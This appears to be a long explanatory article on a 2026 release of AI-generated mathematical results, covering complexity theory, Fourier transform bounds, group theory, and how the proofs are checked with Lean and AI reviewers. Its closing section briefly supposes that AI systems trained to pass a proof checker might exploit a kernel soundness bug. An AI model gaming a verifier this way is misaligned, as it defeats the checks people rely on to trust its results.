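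Researchers had connected many other problems to the conjecture in this way. In the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011), Avi Wigderson of the Institute for Advanced Study called it an "anchor" for an enormous number of approximation problems. If the conjecture is true, a basic version of Goemans and Williamson's optimization step gives the best possible guarantee for a large class of these problems.

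The Max-Cut limit also has a direct proof, in family 102, that starts from older hardness theorems rather than OpenAI's proof of the conjecture. There is a similar direct proof for the problem of choosing the fewest nodes that touch every link. A simple algorithm for that problem repeatedly takes both ends of an uncovered link, and never uses more than twice as many nodes as necessary. The direct proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. An error in the reduction to unique games would not affect these direct proofs.

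These limits apply to guarantees for every possible network, so a program may still find nearly perfect cuts in the networks that engineers use. NP-hardness also doesn't determine how long an exact solution must take. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the time to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) reports that AI has since disproved this hypothesis.

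### The "bizarre code" in OpenAI's proof

Proofs in this area often depend on finding a suitable code, such as the long code for Max-Cut, and a test that reads only a few entries. The test must accept correct encodings almost always and reject tables that are far from correct.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She read OpenAI's manuscript on the night of the release and sent her reactions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them. She wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by "some crazy recursive construction", rather than the long code or its more compact alternative, the short code. She still thought a proof might be possible using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

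On a first reading, Moshkovitz also found the argument very hard to follow. She said the manuscript relies on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't rule out that use, and that the guarantees for the noise test are scattered through the text. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state those guarantees, it combined claims from across the paper.

*What the Machine Invented* calls the new device a "latent alphabet gadget". It uses a much larger hidden set of values and a rule, called the decoder, for reading the visible value from a hidden one. Random noise changes the hidden value but rarely changes what the correct decoder reads. Sufficiently complex linear rules do react to the noise, so the proof can apply an existing theorem about them unchanged. The survey rates the device as new, but it bases this on an AI reading of the manuscript and a literature search,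 and specialists may still find a precedent.

The family also has a Lean proof, so Aaronson was fairly sure the theorem was correct. He added that Moshkovitz could feel vindicated, since many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture.

### L = BPL: computing with very little memory

Suppose a maze has a million rooms joined by two-way passages, and you want to know whether you can get from the entrance to the exit. Marking every room you visit would take a million bits of memory, one for each room.

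You could also wander at random and remember only which room you are in and how many steps you have taken. A room number takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If a path exists, you will very likely reach the exit within a few times n³ steps, and counting that far takes about 60 bits. The method therefore needs about 80 bits, but it has a small chance of missing a reachable exit.

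Complexity theorists call this logarithmic memory, because the number of bits is at most a constant times log n, where n is the size of the input. The program can read the input any number of times but can't write on it. **L** is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve under these conditions. **BPL** is the class a program can solve if it can also use random bits, as long as it always stops and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running the program repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as you like.

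Every problem in L is also in BPL, because a program can ignore the coins. The open question was whether BPL contains any problems that are not in L. In 2004, Omer Reingold showed that the maze is not such a problem by finding a method that solves it with only logarithmic memory and no coins. But his method relies on the passages running both ways, and BPL also includes problems about random walks through one-way passages. One of these, which is as hard as any problem in BPL, is to estimate the probability that a random walk of n steps on a network of n nodes ends at a particular node.

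A program with logarithmic memory may toss millions of coins, too many to store in that memory. This rules out removing the randomness by trying every possible sequence of tosses and counting how often the program answers yes. Noam Nisan found a way to replace the coins with a much shorter random seed, which led to methods that use about (log n)² bits of memory. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to about (log n)^1.5 in the 1990s, and later work improved their bound only slightly. If you ignore constants, these bounds are 400 and 89 bits for n = 2²⁰, compared with the 20 bits that L = BPL requires.

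OpenAI's manuscript, dated 23 September, removes the remaining gap by proving that L = RL = BPL, where RL is the class for coin-tossing programs that can err only by answering no when the answer is yes. Any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in logarithmic memory by tossing coins, it can therefore also solve in logarithmic memory without them.

The L = BPL result surprised almost nobody, unlike the one on the Unique Games Conjecture. William Hoza's survey, *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, had already described L = BPL as a common conjecture. Aaronson wrote that its truth "was never in serious doubt", although a group of researchers had worked on proving it. They lacked a method that worked for every such program.

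The theorem allows the program without coins to use a constant factor more memory, which can make it much slower. A program with 3 log n bits of memory has at most n³ memory states, while one with 30 log n bits can have n³⁰. Random methods may therefore still be better in practice. The theorem also leaves open P = BPP, the corresponding conjecture about time, that any problem programs can solve quickly with coins can also be solved quickly without them.

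### Multiplying numbers with the Fourier transform

To multiply two n-digit numbers, the school method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit multiplications. People believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

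Vitalik uses the example 1234 × 5678 to explain the fastest methods. The 16 digit products fall into seven columns, with the sums

5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32

The last column stands for ones, the column before it for tens, and so on. Carrying from right to left gives 7,006,652. Finding the column sums, an operation called convolution, takes nearly all the work.

The **Fourier transform** turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, in which each entry is a weighted sum of all the original numbers. The weights are chosen so that if you pad the two lists of digits with zeros to length 8, transform both and multiply the matching entries, you get the transform of the column sums. Reversing the transform then gives the sums. This takes 8 multiplications instead of 16, but the three transforms add work, so the method is worthwhile only for long numbers.

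Computing n weighted sums of n numbers directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, is much quicker because it reuses intermediate results. The idea is easiest to see in a related transform, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which has only +1 and −1 as weights. For four numbers a, b, c and d, it consists of

- a + b + c + d
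- a − b + c − d
- a + b − c − d
- a − b − c + d

Calculating each line separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. But you can first work out a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, then combine these in four more operations, making 8 in total. Each time the list doubles in length, the method needs one more round of n operations, where n is the length of the list, so the total is n log₂ n. For n = 2²⁰ that is 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million operations, compared with about a trillion for the direct calculation.

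In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used such transforms to multiply n-bit numbers in about n log n log log n steps. They conjectured that n log n was possible and expected that nothing could be faster. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, confirmed the conjecture almost fifty years later. According to CNRS, the French research organization where van der Hoeven works, the remaining problem was to prove that nothing could be faster.

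David Harvey wrote in an October note on OpenAI's algorithm that n log n was widely believed to be optimal. Nobody had improved on the FFT by more than a constant factor since 1965, and it had been proved optimal for restricted kinds of calculation. The formula's simplicity may also have encouraged the belief. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a similar case, a route-planning problem for which an algorithm guaranteed a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some experts thought that such a "pretty" number had to be the limit, until an algorithm in 2020 improved it by 1/10³⁶.

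### Slightly fewer than n log n steps

The October manuscripts lowered the running time for both problems below n log n, but only very slightly. Aaronson gives the new running time as about n (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's".

At n = 2²⁰, this saves far less than one operation out of 21 million. With exactly Aaronson's exponent, the count would fall to half of n log n only when log n had about three trillion digits. No computer will ever handle such an input. Computer scientists call algorithms like this "galactic". Cook (2026) wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the FFT was no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense".

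The manuscripts still refute the claim that n log n is optimal, since any saving that grows with n is enough to refute it. Other researchers have also used the results. *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (2026), for example, cites the new multiplication algorithm and studies a version of the transform for quantum computers.

Larger savings for the Fourier transform soon followed. In November, *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) proved a bound of n (log n)^(1 − 0.0030201659) in Lean. It refines earlier work by Kartal and Sussman, lowering the exponent by only another 0.0000000059. At n = 2²⁰, the total saving is about 0.9%, ignoring constants.

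The constants are enormous, however, and Yao and Liu's construction suggests why. It uses the 11,640th tensor power of a fixed building block. Taking a tensor power multiplies the block's size by itself repeatedly, so even a two-row block would grow to 2^11640 rows. A small saving in one block can add up over so many copies, but only for inputs far too large to store.

### The November theorem: n times the square root of log n

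On 24 November OpenAI published a 41-page preprint that almost completely settles how many steps the Fourier transform needs in a standard model. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the model is a **linear circuit**. Each step, or gate, forms a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available, with any constants as weights. The method above for a, b, c and d is a linear circuit with 8 gates.

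The theorem shows that, for any ε above 0, about n (log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough, and that every circuit needs at least a constant times n (log n)^(1/2) gates. The minimum number of gates is therefore n times the square root of log n, except for a possible factor that grows more slowly than any power of log n. The theorem covers Fourier transforms of every length and the Walsh–Hadamard transform.

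The proof of the upper bound begins with the Walsh–Hadamard transform. The circuit processes many lists together, with the plus and minus signs suitably shifted. In almost every position, a polynomial then gives the exact result, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of rounds in the usual method. The circuit can correct the other positions separately because they are known in advance. Most of the remaining pages explain how to evaluate the polynomial efficiently and extend the method to other transforms.

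Maier suggests the lower bound may matter more to theorists. Earlier proofs that the FFT is optimal all restricted the circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for instance, allowed no constants with magnitude greater than 1. Without such restrictions, nobody had shown that any explicitly given transform of this kind needs more than a constant times n gates, even though nearly all transforms need far more.

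OpenAI's proof shows that a small circuit for the Fourier transform would give a way to write the transform as the sum of two tables of numbers, one with a lot of repeated structure and one that is mostly zeros. It then shows that no such sum exists if the circuit is much smaller than n √(log n). The bound holds even if the circuit's output contains certain kinds of errors.

OpenAI published Lean proofs of both bounds, and Maier found that the formal statements match the paper. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proofs on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no missing parts or extra assumptions. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker correctly rejected the altered version.

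With constants ignored, the formulas give these numbers of operations for a list of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 numbers:

| Method | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT, 1965 | n log n | 21.0 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about n (log n)^0.9999999999999 | 21.0 million |
| Yao and Liu, November 2026 | n (log n)^0.99698 | 20.8 million |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about n √(log n) | 4.7 million |

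The preprint also gives a polynomial multiplication method with the same exponent, although the Lean proofs don't cover it. Vitalik therefore describes the October algorithm for multiplying integers as "already not optimal". The lower bound doesn't carry over to integers in the same way, because a multiplication algorithm doesn't have to use a Fourier transform, so an even faster one could still exist.

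### Why software may not get any faster

The last two figures for OpenAI in the table differ by a factor of about 4.5, but a program built on the November theorem could easily be slower than the FFT. OpenAI gives no explicit constant for the upper bound. If the new method needed 10 × n √(log n) operations and the FFT needed n log n, the new method would take 47 million operations at this size and the FFT 21 million. The new method would be faster only for lists of more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

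The size of a linear circuit also measures only the number of gates. The weights may be huge or need extreme precision, and the gate count leaves out the work of preparing them. It also leaves out the time a computer spends moving data and reading memory, which Maier says dominates the running time of real FFT programs.

Programmers can gain more by fitting the calculation to the hardware. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) point out in *FlashFFTConv* that the FFT makes poor use of graphics chips. They rearranged FFT-based convolutions to suit the parts of these chips that multiply matrices, which made the convolutions up to 7.93 times as fast as in PyTorch, a widely used software library. That is more than the factor of 4.5 in the table, and it required no new theorem about the number of operations.

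Integer multiplication is an earlier example of how slowly such theorems reach software. When Harvey and van der Hoeven announced their n log n algorithm in 2019, GNU Multiple Precision, a standard library for calculating with large numbers, still relied heavily on the method from 1971, according to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019). The older method is slower in theory by a factor of log log n, but that factor is only about 5 for numbers with a billion bits, and a smaller constant factor can easily make up for it.

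## What do the less famous results look like?

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with praise for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short comments that mathematicians sent to the blog in the days after the release, includes one from the group theorist Xiaolei Wu. Wu looked first at the group theory section of OpenAI's list and found almost all the field's major open problems there.

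### Thompson's group F

In 1965 Richard Thompson defined a group, now called F, whose operations stretch and squeeze the interval from 0 to 1. The graph of each operation rises from 0 to 1 in finitely many straight pieces. The slopes are powers of 2, and the pieces meet only at fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 3/4. For example, one operation squeezes the first half of the interval into the first quarter, slides the third quarter down into the second, and stretches the last quarter to fill the second half.

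Ross Geoghegan conjectured in 1979 that F is not amenable. A group is amenable if it has finite sets of elements that its basic operations barely disturb. The whole numbers under addition are amenable. If you add 1 to every number from 1 to 1,000, only one of the 1,000 results falls outside the set, and a longer run of numbers makes that fraction as small as you like.

A free group, by contrast, is not amenable. Its elements are strings of two operations and their inverses, and nothing cancels except an operation next to its own inverse. There are 4 strings of length 1 and 12 of length 2, and each further step triples the number. Whatever maximum length you choose, about two thirds of the strings have exactly that length, so one more operation pushes a large share of them out of the set. Other finite sets of strings also lose a large share of their members this way.

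The usual way to show that a group is not amenable is to find a free group inside it, but Matthew Brin and Craig Squier proved in 1985 that F contains none. The standard ways of building amenable groups don't produce F either. Mathematicians had announced proofs that F is amenable and proofs that it isn't, but their colleagues found errors in them.

OpenAI's model proved that Geoghegan was right. Wu had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT and guessed that those attempts failed because they didn't use the newest model or enough tokens.

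### The Boone–Higman conjecture

You can describe many groups by a few basic operations and some rules about them. The rotations of a square, for example, need only one operation, the quarter turn r, and one rule, r⁴ = 1, where 1 means doing nothing. The **word problem** is to find an algorithm that decides, for any string of operations, whether it equals 1. This is easy for the square, because a string of r's equals 1 exactly when its length is a multiple of 4. But in the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone showed that some groups with finitely many operations and rules have no such algorithm.

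The word problem always has an algorithm if the group is also simple. In a simple group, any new rule that was not already true makes every operation equal 1. To test a string w, you run two searches side by side:

- The first search lists everything that follows from the rules, and stops if it reaches w = 1.
- The second adds w = 1 as a new rule, and stops if it can then show that every basic operation equals 1.

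If w equals 1, the first search eventually stops. If w doesn't equal 1, the new rule makes every element of the group equal 1, so the second search eventually stops. The same method works for any group with finitely many basic operations that is contained in a simple group of this kind.

In the 1970s Boone and Graham Higman conjectured the converse, that every group with finitely many basic operations and an algorithm for its word problem sits inside a simple group with finitely many operations and rules. OpenAI's manuscript proves this in full, so an algorithmic property and an algebraic one describe exactly the same groups.

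Wu was struck that the simple group could even be of type F∞, a stronger condition that requires finitely many relations among the rules, finitely many relations among those relations, and so on. Wu had expected such a day about a year later. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, listed the conjecture among more than a dozen problems in the release that he cares about.

### Two counterexamples in topology

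Topologists can turn a group into a shape whose loops combine the way the group's elements do, and which has no higher-dimensional holes. For the whole numbers, the shape can be a circle, where each number counts how many times a loop goes round. For pairs of whole numbers, it can be the surface of a doughnut, because a loop can go round a doughnut in two directions. The group's geometric dimension is the lowest dimension such a shape can have, which is 1 for the whole numbers and 2 for the pairs.

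Algebraists define another dimension, the cohomological dimension, without using any shape. In 1957, Samuel Eilenberg and Tudor Ganea studied how the two dimensions are related. Their work and later theorems showed that the two could differ only for a group whose cohomological dimension is 2 but whose shape needs three dimensions. OpenAI's model refuted the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, which says that no such group exists.

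Wu called the answer "not so surprising, perhaps", but wondered how the proof worked. Mathematicians already had a reason to doubt the conjecture, because in 1997 Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady proved that it and a conjecture that goes back to J. H. C. Whitehead in 1941 could not both be true. Whitehead had asked whether every connected part of a two-dimensional shape without higher holes must also lack higher holes. Wu noted with some relief that Whitehead's conjecture had not been disproved. Now that the first conjecture is known to be false, Bestvina and Brady's theorem no longer gives a reason to doubt Whitehead's.

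The second counterexample concerns a question Armand Borel raised in 1953. Suppose two closed manifolds, which are finite shapes without edges, have the same dimension and no higher holes, and their loops combine in the same way. Borel asked whether the two must be the same shape, apart from stretching and bending. The answer is yes for surfaces, and Grigori Perelman's work in the early 2000s implies that it is also yes in three dimensions. The model's counterexample shows that in four dimensions the two can be different.

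This refutes the Borel conjecture as a statement about every dimension. But mathematicians have proved it for many groups in dimensions five and above, and those theorems still hold.

These counterexamples are much harder to check than n = 40 in the formula for primes, which anyone can verify in seconds. Refuting Borel's conjecture requires proving that no amount of stretching and bending turns one four-dimensional shape into the other. A computer can't do that by trying deformations one at a time, because there are infinitely many.

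### Coloring the plane, a partial result

OpenAI's model ruled out five colors for the plane-coloring problem, which goes back to Edward Nelson in 1950. The problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color.

The argument that three colors are not enough uses only seven points. Two triangles with sides of length 1, glued together along one side, make a diamond. With three colors, the two far tips must have the same color, because each is one unit from both ends of the shared side. A copy of the diamond can be turned around one tip until its other tip is one unit from the original's other tip. Those two outer tips must both have the same color as the tip the diamonds share, so they match each other. But they are one unit apart, which breaks the rule.

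Seven colors are enough because you can tile the plane with hexagons slightly less than one unit across and color them in a suitable repeating pattern. De Grey's proof that four colors are too few used a network of 1,581 points. A theorem from 1951 shows that if five colors are too few for the whole plane, they are too few for some finite set of points.

The manuscript refutes the claim that five colors are always enough. The answer to Nelson's question could still be six or seven, so a reader could reasonably classify the manuscript as either a refutation or a partial result.

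### Known methods in unexpected places

Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he considers as far apart as two problems can be. The technique replaces a manifold with a layered object from ergodic theory, a field that studies the long-run behavior of moving systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on a notion of curvature that depends on the volumes of large balls, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Sauer said both papers appear in the solutions, which he called "deeply creative".

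The model had also combined existing tools in its proofs about the unit-distance conjecture and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A technique that works on two distant problems may work on others, so these proofs could be useful to people who don't care about the original questions. Aaronson knows of no direct practical application for any of the 372 results. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these results could use them to do many new things, some of practical value.

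### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

By the end of the summer, there were good reasons to think so. AI had refuted the unit-distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and a hypothesis about flows in networks, and constructed a group that is not sofic. It also seemed natural that a machine would be good at this, since it can try many candidates without getting tired.

Only 78 of the October release's results (21%) are counterexamples, so the release does not fit that view well. Leech and colleagues describe the rest as general proofs, which prove or disprove a statement about every case. A general proof can also give a negative answer. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions has to rule out every possible algorithm.

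The category's boundaries are also unclear. OpenAI's theorem about F concerns a single group and confirms what Geoghegan expected. But mathematicians once conjectured that every non-amenable group contains a free group. The same proof could have made F a famous counterexample if Alexander Ol'shanskii had not already refuted that conjecture with another group in 1980.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on this list, compared with about a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. djbinder concluded that the data do not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

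The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse than people at finding counterexamples. If there were 60 AI results, for instance, replacing three other proofs with counterexamples would raise the share from 20% to 25%. The 21% for October is not directly comparable with either figure because it includes partial results. Among full solutions alone, the share could be as high as a third, which is more than the human share.

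All these percentages describe only the problems the model solved. Measuring its skill at each kind of problem also requires knowing how many of that kind it tried. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and nobody knows how many of the claims in them are false. The table shows how much this matters, assuming for simplicity that each problem is a claim that is either true or has a counterexample.

| Share of the 4,000 claims that are false | Success rate on false claims | Success rate on true claims |
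|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 21% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 10.5% |

If only a tenth of the claims are false, the model was more than twice as successful at disproving false claims as at proving true ones. If nearly a third are false, it was more successful at proving true ones. The release therefore shows that AI can do considerably more than find counterexamples, but it can't show whether finding them is what AI does best.

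### How many of the best-known problems has AI solved?

djbinder also counted how many of the 100 most-mentioned open problems had been resolved. The total was 32 in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

At most 31 problems in those 34 years is an average of less than one a year. The recent rate of 32 in six months, or 64 a year, is about 70 times as high. The count covers the whole wave of AI results, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's release alone. djbinder notes that AI systems solved some of the recent problems on their own, and people with heavy AI assistance solved others.

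The comparison with earlier decades is inexact because problems' ranks change over time. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, still appears in many papers, but as a theorem. A ranking based on recent papers about open problems would leave it out and make the 1990s look less productive. A ranking that includes every mention since the proof may rank it too high. But the resulting error would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 70.

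### What a count of mentions can't measure

Some conjectures share a name, so anyone counting mentions has to separate them. "The Borel conjecture" can mean Armand Borel's question about manifolds or a conjecture about sets of real numbers that Émile Borel published in 1919. Hugo Hadwiger has one well-known conjecture about coloring networks and another about covering convex bodies with smaller copies. The question of whether F is amenable usually appears without a name, so a search for a named conjecture would miss most papers about it.

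Problems in large fields also get more mentions, whether or not they are important, because those fields produce more papers. Mentions do reflect importance when they come from theorems that assume the result, as thousands of papers assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists don't always agree about which problems matter, even in their own fields. After the release, Wu saw people on social media arguing that the solved problems in their areas were not so important.

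Related problems make the count harder to interpret. For example, if a list ranks the question about Siegel zeros separately from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a proof of the hypothesis removes both entries.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), the source of the "top 500" claim about the release, instead has language models compare problems two at a time and pick the more important one. A statistical model then turns these choices into a ranking. The criteria include a problem's practical impact and centrality to its field, but also its fame.

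In its edition of 6 October, 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%, are in number theory and arithmetic geometry. Number theory makes up only 8.3% of OpenAI's result families, although OpenAI may have filed some arithmetic geometry elsewhere. Another 243 entries on the list are open problems with some special cases already solved. A count of "resolved" problems leaves out such progress.

Unlike a simple total, even an imperfect ranking leaves out questions that nobody cares about. Tao (2026) pointed out on Mastodon in September that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π. Most such questions reveal nothing about other problems, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. He compared mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Good problems could become scarce in the same way if AI solves them faster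 than mathematicians find new ones. djbinder's count of 32 solved problems measures how quickly AI is using up the well-known ones, but leaves out any good new questions that the proofs raise.

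## Are the proofs correct, and who has checked them?

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs at release for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156. The other 216 or so had only a written proof, and no journal had reviewed any of them. The day after release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of an error. None of them had Lean code.

### How much of the release Lean covers

Actu Alt Plus's 22% is a share of manuscripts (162 of 722), while OpenAI's 42% is a share of "top-line results", as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes. The two figures are consistent if nearly every covered family had only one manuscript with a Lean proof.

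A count from November doesn't fit this explanation so well. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252, or 35% of the manuscripts.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---:|
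| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | Manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked | 162 of 722 (22%) |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | Results with a complete Lean proof | 42%, about 156 of 372 |
| Quanta Magazine | 11 November | Results released with a formal proof | about a third |
| Xena | 12 November | Theorems with some Lean code | 290 |
| Xena | 12 November | Theorems whose Lean code states the main result | about 252 |

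OpenAI had promised more formalizations, so it may have added about 90 between 8 October and 12 November, which would have raised the share of manuscripts with a Lean proof of the main result from 22% to 35%. But Buzzard also writes that about 45% of the papers "came with" some Lean code, which suggests that most of the code was there from the start and that Actu Alt Plus used a narrower definition. In that case, the share may have hardly changed.

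The 38 theorems with incomplete code include Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an inequality between numbers that measure how complicated a singular point is. It had been open since 1960. The manuscript claims to prove it in full, but the Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even that an impressive achievement, and notes that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the code for the homotopy hypothesis, which relates shapes to algebraic structures built from paths, probably has the same limitation.

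Lean proofs don't cover famous problems much better than the rest. *What the Machine Invented*, the release's survey of techniques, examines 38 families chosen for their prominence. It first labeled 19 of them as having a Lean proof of the headline result, and another five as having one only for a companion result. One of the five is Mahler's conjecture on convex bodies, where Lean covers only bodies that are symmetric about their center. Another is Erdős's conjecture about evenly spaced runs, which other accounts of the release describe as fully checked. Anyone who wants to use that theorem can check the Lean file to see what it states.

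### Three withdrawals and fourteen repairs

All three withdrawals resulted from a sign error in one manuscript, a plus where there should have been a minus or the reverse. Such an error is sometimes harmless, but if an argument needs two equal terms to cancel, the wrong sign makes them add instead. Retraction Watch, citing OpenAI's announcement, reported that the error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

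One of the withdrawn papers was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or an outside reader found the mistake.

By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for research mathematics, and Axiom Math's discovery of 96 errors in published papers on finite simple groups supports their view. On 12 November Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals.

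The withdrawals and repairs affect 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a poor estimate of the share that contain errors, because it counts only errors that people found, reported and fixed in the first few days. Most of the manuscripts are long and technical, and few people are qualified to read any one of them.

### What an AI reviewer found in eleven papers

A closer examination of a few papers found far more mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a Stanford system that looks for errors in written proofs. A language model splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists anything that might be wrong in each. Further model calls then check, for each suspected error separately, whether it is real and whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof.

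OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, every one presented as a solution to a central problem in its field. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but the main conclusions of all 11 still held after revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) names some of the topics, including unit distances in the plane and the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a segment of length 1 in every direction. The October release also has a family of manuscripts on the Kakeya problem, but some of the 11 preprints may predate that release.

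The researchers chose these 11 papers because they were on central problems, and such papers may have longer and harder proofs than OpenAI's others. If the 11 had been a random sample, you could be fairly confident that more than three quarters of all the papers contain such a mistake, because with a true share of 76%, the chance of finding one in all 11 would be only about 5%. Even though the sample was not random, many of the October manuscripts probably still contain mistakes that nobody has reported. The results for these 11 suggest that most such mistakes can be repaired.

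A clean report from OSVerify would be much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than a reported error would be that it is wrong. In a test on research-level problems, OSVerify wrongly rejected no more than 5% of the valid solutions but accepted 42% of the invalid ones. That test used a fairly weak model. The researchers used stronger models for the OpenAI papers but did not measure how many errors those models miss.

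Repeating an AI review also adds less assurance than independent checks would. Three mathematicians had used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Anthropic and OpenAI models and a review by humans found no errors in an early draft, but OSVerify found a mistake. If each of the twelve AI rounds had independently had a 1/2 chance of missing it, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096, so the reviewers more likely shared a weakness that made them miss it.

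### Does the Lean theorem match the written one?

A complete Lean proof rules out errors like a wrong sign, because Lean's kernel would reject the step. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless translation lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The translated statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

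Even careful people often make such slips. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal, into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations (22%). Seven others matched the original paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false.

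The rate in the October release should be lower, because those 50 statements did not yet have proofs. Nobody can prove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so anyone who tried would soon discover the problem. A completed proof rules out false translations. A translation can still be true but too weak, for example because it covers only a special case or contains a condition that nothing satisfies.

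How hard it is to find these depends on how much a reader has to read. OpenAI's theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is one of the easiest to inspect. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The essential part can be written in one line:

```
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (hs : 7/8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

In words, if s is a complex number with real part greater than 7/8, then ζ(s) is not 0. The only thing left to check is whether `riemannZeta` is correctly defined as the zeta function, and many people had used and examined that definition before the release. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. That value is not 0, so it doesn't affect the theorem.

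Leech and colleagues conclude that this statement leaves "little room for rigging". They link to an outside replication of the check, which a programmer posted on GitHub as davegoldblatt. The theorem also follows from the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published on 20 November and the Lean community certified the next day.

At the other extreme, a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of new definitions to describe the groups it lists. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have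 made the theorem false.

### Running the code

Someone outside the company also has to compile the Lean files, which can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

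The kernel can have errors too. In August 2026 Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of something false. AI systems trained to get proofs past a checker might find and exploit such a flaw, so rerunning proofs on a corrected kernel is safest. A correct proof can also fail to compile if it was written for a different version of Mathlib.

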